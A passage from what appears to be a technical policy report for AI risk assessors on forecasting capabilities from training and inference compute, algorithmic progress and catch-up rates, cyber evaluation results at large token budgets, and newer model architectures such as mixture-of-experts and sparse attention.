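The curve also depends on the training recipe. Running the last step of the model's calculations at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the small one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A company that forecasts a competitor's progress from its own curve therefore assumes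 that the competitor has found no better recipe.

Forecasts for other kinds of task are weaker still. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The S-curve and a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fitted the early data about equally well. After step 200, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the simpler law, while the model trained on both levelled off. Forecasts of mathematics scores held up well, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

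Cheng and colleagues also found that, on mathematics tests, reinforcement learning usually raised the success rate of single attempts but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per problem, down from 3.24, so it may have dropped a rare strategy that some problems needed. On a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. An assessor who looks only at first attempts could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a user who tries many times will get.

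The newest public cost figures come from Xiaomi. Reinforcement learning costing $2.6 million raised its larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6, and $0.9 million raised the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7. These figures exclude pre-training, but anyone who starts from a good open-weight model doesn't have to pay for that. Xiaomi has also published training tasks and software for others to use.

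### How a finished model spends compute

A model can use additional inference compute in several ways:

- It can reason for longer before answering, which gives it room to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again.
- It can make many attempts, which helps only if somebody, or some program, can recognise a success.
- It can use tools. An agent runs a program, reads the error message and edits the code, and each round uses more tokens. When the record grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces the older part with a summary.
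- Several agents can work in parallel, each on a different part of a task or a different approach, while another combines their results.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared some ways of spending inference compute at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They covered up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets mostly 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Spreading a budget over separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks such as repairing software, probably because an agent there builds on its earlier work, which a fresh attempt discards. Letting the model submit more than one answer helped on all five benchmarks where they tested it.

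### Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded from the o1 charts that progress through compute is likely to slow and become more expensive for users. In the charts, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores by about 33 points, while a hundredfold increase in inference raised them by about 60. To gain 60 points from reinforcement learning, a developer would need a hundredfold increase twice over, or 10,000 times the compute. Ord also argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Developers pay for training once, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use. If a million tasks cost $10,000 to run and better results need ten times the tokens, every further million tasks will cost $100,000.

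Epoch AI accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but argues that the burden of longer outputs may not last, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, another reached the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI also objects that the figure of 10,000 rests on a few points from charts without numbers. Better methods can change the slope too. The recipe developed by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast as an older one, though at much smaller scale.

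Another reply is that spending is rising partly because the tasks are longer. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, distinguishes this from spending more on the same task. If an agent uses ten times the tokens to do ten hours of work instead of one, each hour of work costs the same as before. Redwood Research estimates that on tasks leading models complete half the time, the models cost about 3% of what a human would, and that this share has not risen. If that held for hacking, a job for which an expert charges $5,000 would cost about $150.

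The 10,000-fold figure seems too unreliable to use in a forecast. There is much better support for Ord's broader point that what a model can do depends increasingly on how much someone spends on each task. For a risk assessor, a high price is at best a temporary barrier, though prices may not fall smoothly. Epoch AI also expects a compute shortage to raise the price of the best models for long agent tasks, even as cheaper models catch up with what today's best models can do.

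### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times more training compute than the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the likely drop to new reasoning methods, which made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. Before these methods, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training that uses the new methods.

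OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for the necessary experiments. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total.

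Anyone forecasting GPT-5's abilities from its training compute alone would have expected a decline. This fits Pimpale and colleagues' finding that release dates predicted benchmark scores better than training compute did.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws built around the scale of pre-training will be poorly suited to AI whose capability comes from elsewhere. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the Act's wording suggests, because it gives officials a clear cut-off when they can't examine every model. He recommends that regulators also monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms.

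Xiaomi's larger model uses 42 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb. Whether it crosses the threshold depends on how much compute the later training stages add. Its users' inference compute does not count unless a regulator interprets "cumulative compute used for training" very broadly.

### Cyber results at larger budgets

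The best evidence on inference budgets and dangerous capabilities comes from cybersecurity. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models did. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

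AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports later tests as time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is extrapolated beyond the longest task in the suite, which AISI puts at 12 hours, but the horizon clearly increased with more tokens. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

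The token budget affects forecasts as well as scores. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Measure 1.1 requires a company to estimate when it will reach its next systemic risk tier, and a company that uses the low-budget trend could pick too late a date.

More compute does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual budget. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. AISI's cyber tests also told the agent whether it had succeeded. Such feedback is fairly realistic for a break-in, where the attacker can usually see the result, but much less so for a biological weapon, where a mistake in the instructions might go unnoticed until someone did the laboratory work.

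### Choosing and reporting a budget

Suppose a company has decided that a model belongs in a higher risk tier if it breaks into a certain simulated network in at least 15% of attempts. It makes 100 attempts at each of four token limits, with these invented results:

| Token limit per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | $0.80 | $80 |
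| 5 million | 8 | $3 | $38 |
| 20 million | 20 | $8 | $40 |
| 80 million | 28 | $25 | $89 |

With the same parameters, the model is in the lower tier at 5 million tokens and in the higher tier at 20 million. Reporting only the 8% would be accurate but misleading. The success rate is still rising at 80 million tokens, so 28% is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The last column shows what an attacker would care about. With $40, an attacker could make 13 attempts at the 5-million limit or five at the 20-million limit. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about two in three at either limit, far above the 15% in the company's rule. If the price of running the model halves, $40 will buy ten attempts at the 20-million limit, and the chance of at least one success will rise to 89%. A real defender might notice the first failures and block the rest, so these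 figures suit targets that an attacker can probe repeatedly without being caught.

The company should therefore estimate what the attackers it has in mind could spend, allow for compute getting cheaper over the period the assessment covers, and test up to that budget. The expense is often modest. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its suite would cost roughly $3,500. The hardest tasks cost much more, and AISI is working on forecasting high-budget results from cheaper runs. It also wants to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks.

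McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success as a curve against inference compute, describe the rest of the set-up, and compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. This comparison matters for any company that wants to treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an old one, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. Two models that perform similarly at 2 million tokens may perform very differently at 50 million.

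A company that hosts its own model can limit how much inference compute each user gets, or at least investigate accounts that run very long or repeated attempts. Once it publishes the parameters, it loses that control, and the relevant compute budget becomes that of the best-funded attacker who might download them.

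## How fast do algorithms improve, and who benefits?

A company's filters protect the public only until somebody else offers an equally capable model without safeguards. How long that takes depends largely on how fast the compute needed to train such a model falls. Published estimates of that decline range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. Researchers also disagree about whether small developers gain as much from better methods as large ones do.

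### Estimating the rate from past models

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. At 3× a year, a result that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP last year takes 3 × 10^24 this year and will take 10^24 next year. The factor is hard to measure because developers have adopted better methods and bought more compute at the same time, and it isn't obvious how much each contributed to better results.

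In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) modified the Chinchilla formula for loss so that each parameter and each training token counts for more as the years pass. They estimated the growth rates from hundreds of past models. For example, if a year of better methods makes each parameter count as 1.5 and each token as 2, a developer can reach the same loss with two-thirds of the parameters and half the tokens, which takes a third of the compute. They found roughly this threefold saving each year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023, which compounds to about 22,000× over the whole period.

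The calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill argues that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of its own work. With updated data, the 95% interval around the 3× estimate runs from 1.5× to 64×.

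*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures algorithmic progress on its common scale of ability instead of by loss. It uses the formula C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute raises ability, and b is the quality of the methods. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models in each family share the same methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

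The three families contain only twelve models, and the estimates from them vary widely. Llama 2 gives about 4× a year and Llama 3.1 about 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Still, the central estimate implies that ability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stopped growing, more than half the actual pace of 0.55.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated the rate of progress without a statistical model. Scher chose a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute required fell by 16× a year on the median line and by about 60× on a weighted average. Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval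 from 2× to 200×.

Much of the gap between 3× and 60× exists because the two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated the gains from better methods at the frontier, at a given level of compute. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly others can match what a leader has already done. Followers know that the result is possible, may have read how to achieve it, and can train on the leader's output. Scher's data also covers 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out. To estimate when other developers will match a model, an assessor needs the catch-up rate.

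The 60× figure depends heavily on a few models. At one score, the trend line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about as well with far less, so the line falls by almost 30,000× a year. When Scher removed Grok 3 and one large Llama model, the average dropped to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. A critic commenting on the post added that newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks, and that reasoning models spend more compute on each answer, but still expected the compute needed for a given score to fall about 13-fold over the following year. A catch-up rate of 10× to 20× therefore seems more defensible than 60×. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress in general, including post-training, is about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

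### Do large developers gain more?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions that account for the 22,000× gain. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. They trained small Transformers, the architecture behind most of today's language models, and replaced modern components, such as the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the method for tracking word order, with older ones. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

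Most components saved less than a factor of two in compute, and their gains overlapped. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of language model, to the Transformer, the changes saved 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. Published estimates for better data and other techniques that the experiments didn't test raised the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

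Their explanation is that some inventions save more compute at larger scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one with components from around 2017 improved at nearly the same rate with scale, so the newer components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

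Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level that notable models had reached by 2023 on the trend they used. At that scale they could account for a total gain of 3,360×:

- Moving from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 352×, if developers scaled them as Kaplan and colleagues had advised.
- Switching to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data adds 3.7×.
- Everything else adds about 2.6×.

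Because the gains multiply, we compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. The move to Transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training data make up 88% of the total on that scale, and both save more as compute grows. At 10^16 FLOP, all the inventions combined might reduce the compute needed by only 20×, less than the roughly 32× gain from a decade of better chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large compute budgets, and that a limit on compute could slow it substantially.

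This result also means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline architecture, and can be high even when nobody has invented anything. A developer might use one design for years and only make its models larger. If that design always needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer, measured progress against ordinary Transformers is zero. Against LSTMs, which fall further behind at larger scales, the same series of models would show efficiency rising by 63% a year.

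These findings rest on very small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. The main conclusion held when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% either way, but the exact multipliers could easily be wrong. The contrast between 20× and 3,360× also exaggerates a real small developer's disadvantage. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second reaches 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds, and even a hobbyist can use far more than that. Anyone starting today can also use a Transformer from the outset. Large developers will keep this advantage only if the gains from the next inventions also depend on scale.

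Epoch AI thinks scale explains only part of the progress, because models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. It suspects the cause is better data, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In September 2026, Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by 12× compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by 3.7×. Together, they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years.

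That is the lowest of the recent estimates, and it is probably too low for large models. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data (text written by other models) or post-training. They also note that many model improvements let developers use more compute without the training run breaking down, which doesn't show up as a compute saving in a small experiment. On the other hand, small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully selected text.

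If most of the gains come from data, who benefits depends on who owns it. Anyone can download the text collections that Patel and Han used, so followers get that gain almost immediately. Expert-written examples and reinforcement learning tasks are harder to get. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and a small developer would have to pay for its own or find another way to copy the results.

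### From a rate to a date

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log r years.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
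| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Scher, median | 16× | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A company that blocks this capability in its own model could therefore expect a developer with a tenth of its compute to catch up in five years or in seven months, depending on which row it uses. The lower rows fit the question better because they measure catch-up, but their numbers are also the least stable. For planning, a company might use 6× a year as a fairly slow case and 16× as a fast one, which gives it ten to fifteen months.

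Training costs for attackers and rivals fall faster than algorithmic progress alone would imply, because the price of compute also falls. If chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the cost of training falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. A tenfold drop then takes 1.6 years, compared with 2.1 years from better algorithms alone.

### Leaders and followers

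*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leading developers, gets a better model for the same money.

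Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on a training run, a smaller company $100 million and a research group $1 million, and the leader achieves a new capability today. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, the smaller company can achieve it in 1.6 years and the research group in 4.8. But by the time the smaller company catches up, the leader's $1 billion buys what $10 billion would buy now, and the leader may have found another capability that nobody else can afford.

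Dangerous capabilities would probably follow the same pattern. A few large developers usually encounter them first, so these developers' tests and release decisions matter most. Pilz and colleagues call the time before a capability reaches malicious actors a "critical period", in which governments can prepare, for instance by having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. These developers can also use their better models for defence. That may work against some cyberattacks, but an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

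The critical period could be longer or shorter than this simple model suggests. It assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of new methods at once, and that people use only AI models they have trained themselves. In practice, leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret. Some dangerous abilities may also never have required much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

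In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink anyway. They compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve by 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve by 2.8× a year. Loss follows a version of the Chinchilla law, L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is effective compute.

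With these numbers, the leader's advantage in loss grows to a peak of about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.03 after fifteen, because each further multiplication of compute lowers the loss by less. By year ten, the leader is paying about $336 million for an advantage of 0.09.

The arithmetic is sound, but it may be a poor guide to danger. A small difference in loss can mean a large difference in skill, as it did between Gopher and Chinchilla. The three researchers find that leaders keep their advantage for longer on tasks with several steps, and they are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning or for contests in which a slight edge decides who wins. Attacks on defended networks are contests of this kind. Their data is also mixed. Among models that users could run for a similar low price, scores moved closer to the best available. For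 training, they had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for compute, and the gap seemed constant or growing.

*Meek Models* is also in some tension with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the same three researchers co-wrote. *Meek Models* assumes that better algorithms help a $1,000 run as much as a huge one. If the meek developer gained only 20× from algorithms over ten years, the gap at the end would be about 0.30 instead of 0.09. This is an extreme case, since the 20× applies to far smaller runs. But it suggests that an assessor shouldn't count on quick convergence or rule it out. A company could reasonably plan for both a follower that matches its present model and a leader that has moved on to a more dangerous one.

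### Shorter routes to the same capability

The dates in the table assume that a follower trains a new model from the beginning. Often there is a cheaper way.

An existing model can be improved without expensive retraining, for example by giving it tools or a better way of working through problems. Davidson and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Epoch AI, estimated that individual techniques of this kind usually helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. At 3× a year, a single technique is therefore equivalent to between one and a half and three years of algorithmic progress. The estimates are rough, and techniques that help on one task may do nothing on another. But if a gain like the tenfold one from reasoning methods carried over to hacking, an open-weight model trained with 10^25 FLOP could suddenly hack as well as one trained with 10^26. A company has to allow for such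 gains before it publishes a model just below a dangerous level, since it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", so the student doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's language ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Imitation alone won't take a follower beyond the frontier, but these limits hardly matter for catching up. A leader that sells access to its model may be supplying its rivals with training material, so the period of protection could start to run out as soon as the model goes on sale. The leader can slow this down by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk.

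Running a model also gets cheaper. Scher reports that the price per token for a fixed score has been falling by about 37× to 82× a year, but this overstates the saving because newer models often use many more tokens. *Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, accounts for the extra tokens and finds a fall of 5× to 10× a year on demanding benchmarks, the same range that Epoch AI cited in its reply to Ord. It attributes about 3× a year to algorithms after removing the effects of competition and better chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and with Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year. *Price of Progress* measures the cost of using models and Epoch AI measures the compute needed to train them, so the similar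 figures don't independently confirm one another.

For safeguards, the 5× to 10× drop matters most. A year later, the $40 break-in from the previous section's example would cost $4 to $8.

Open-weight models can shorten the protection the most. Pilz and colleagues note that publishing a model's parameters spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly. A forecaster can measure how far open-weight models lag by taking the best one available and finding when a closed model first performed as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters, came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute.

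The lag between leading companies suggests how short the protection could get. In late 2025, the ten most capable models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that pace, 0.2 units is a little over four months. If the developer of the tenth-best model had published its parameters, anyone could have had the capabilities that the leader was keeping private about four months earlier, even if training an equivalent model from scratch would have taken them two years. Four months may be enough to fix the software flaws that a new model can find, but it is probably too short to change how every supplier of synthetic DNA checks its customers.

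## Can a new architecture upset the forecast?

The forecasts so far assume that developers will keep building models in roughly the same way. A new architecture could make those forecasts wrong and weaken safeguards that depend on how today's models work. On present evidence, recent designs have made long tasks much cheaper to run, but there is little sign that they have changed how quickly ability grows with training compute.

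### Where a Transformer spends its compute

A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers (DeepSeek-V3 has 61). Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes a "query" for the current token, compares it with a "key" for every earlier token, and blends the earlier tokens' "values" in proportion to how well their keys match the query. The feed-forward part then multiplies the result by large tables of parameters.

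The feed-forward work is the same for every token, at about two FLOP per parameter. The attention work per token grows with the length of the text, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles the feed-forward work but roughly quadruples the attention work.

Attention also uses memory, because the software stores keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the cache's size as 516 kilobytes per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses the entries. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 52 and 7 gigabytes, respectively. The chip must reread the stored entries for every new token, so memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does.

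### Mixture-of-experts and the DeepSeek-V3 calculation

A mixture-of-experts model reduces feed-forward computation. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and selects only the highest-scoring few. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes through eight experts that the router picks and one that all tokens share.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute needs the active parameters, because the others do no work on that token:

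6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total instead would give 6.0 × 10^25, 18 times too much. The chips' running time confirms this. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. The lower figure implies 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, about a third of what the chip can do at ordinary precision. The higher figure implies 6.2 × 10^15, about three times the chip's maximum even at the low precision DeepSeek used for much of the work.

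Other estimates are similar. Zhao and colleagues estimate training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The difference is probably mostly because the rule of thumb leaves out attention. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an outside analysis, estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows earlier scaling laws. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is consistent with these figures, but it covers only the official training run, not the research and trial runs before it.

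The inputs for newer models come from *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | FLOP from active parameters | FLOP if one wrongly counts all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
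| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

Even the number of "active" parameters is becoming ambiguous. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The table uses 16 billion because a model in training has to predict every token. The table also leaves out 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory, of which the model uses only a few at a time.

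A ratio of 18 to 1 between total and active parameters does not mean an 18-fold saving, because a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, would probably perform better than DeepSeek-V3 if it had the same 671 billion. The saving should be measured against a dense model that performs equally well. Gundlach and colleagues put that saving at about 2×, a figure they took from the literature without testing it. Zhao and colleagues report a larger difference, with DeepSeek-V3 matching or beating Llama 3.1 405B using a tenth of the compute per token. But the two models also differ in their training data and methods, so the difference can't all be attributed to the architecture.

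Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the formula for loss, which has a single term for size. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published coefficients, that term is 0.104 for 37 billion active parameters and 0.039 for 671 billion total parameters. The difference of 0.065 is almost as large as the improvement from ten times the compute in the Chinchilla example. A forecaster therefore needs a curve fitted to mixture-of-experts models, and can't simply choose one of the two counts.

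The total parameter count still limits who can run a model, since all the experts must be in memory. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete DeepSeek-V3 runs on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens a second. At that speed, the 50 million tokens that AISI gave its cyber agents would take about a month. That is slow for an attacker, but the attacker would need no data centre and no company's permission. Larger models are harder to host. Kimi (2026) recommends running Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 64 or more AI chips.

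### Cheaper attention

Sparse attention limits how many earlier tokens the model uses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version in which a small "indexer" gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention calculation uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one token in 62.

DeepSeek added this to a finished model. It first trained the indexer to imitate the model's existing attention, then trained the whole model on 944 billion more tokens, about 6% of the number used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The old and new versions scored similarly on DeepSeek's benchmarks and in public voting on Chatbot Arena. The new version scored four points higher on one independent test with long texts. Anyone with enough compute could convert an open-weight model the same way, so an assessor can't treat a published model's running costs as fixed.

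The indexer still has to score every earlier token. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) points out that the indexer's computation still quadruples when the text doubles, and that on long enough texts it can require more computation than the attention calculation it supports.

*DeepSeek-V4* goes further by merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens before the model searches them, while keeping the most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute per token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. For V4.1-Flash, compute per token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. The main part of its cache takes 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens.

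These are the developer's own figures, and the V4.1-Flash comparison weights operations by precision. An 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit operation, and a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter. Some of the saving between generations may therefore come from lower-precision arithmetic. That still saves money on suitable chips, but the weighted figures aren't comparable with a plain FLOP count.

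Attention that needs less compute can upset a forecast of what attackers can afford. If compute alone set the price, someone whose agent works near the million-token limit could buy 3.7 times as many tokens with V4-Pro as with V3.2 for the same money. That is almost two doublings of the token budget, and each doubling raised the success rate in AISI's cyber tests. A new architecture can therefore make a model more dangerous at a given budget without raising its score on any short test.

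### Designs that replace attention or written reasoning

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size, which the model updates after each token. The computation per token then stays the same however long the text is. State-space models work in a similar way, with an update rule borrowed from the mathematics of control systems. In both, the fixed summary can't hold every detail of a long text, so the model may lose an exact name or number from much earlier.

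Developers therefore often build hybrids. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and full attention in the other 24, or about a quarter. Moonshot AI had used almost the same share of full attention in a model one fifty-eighth the size, and the median among seven models from 2026 is also about a quarter. Qwen3-Next, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a similar mix. The cache in such a hybrid still grows with the text, but only in about a quarter of the layers.

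Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks or random tokens and fill in or revise many positions at once over several rounds. This can be fast if a few rounds are enough, but the usual KV cache doesn't work without changes. Each round also processes the whole passage, so the estimate of two FLOP per parameter per token must be multiplied by the number of rounds.

Other designs reason in hidden states. They feed the model's internal numbers back into it, or run the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, whereas an ordinary reasoning model writes its intermediate steps as text and then reads them back. Reasoning in hidden states might save many tokens, but a token count would then understate these designs' inference compute, and people could no longer read the steps.

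### A steeper slope or a lower curve?

For a long-range forecast, the most important question about a new design is whether its advantage grows with scale. A model's loss, minus the part that no model can remove, is roughly K/C^γ, where C is training compute. A design that lowers K reduces this loss by the same percentage at every level of compute. If γ = 0.10, lowering K by 6.7% halves the compute needed to reach any given loss. A design that raises γ makes the loss fall faster as compute increases, so the fraction of compute it saves grows with scale.

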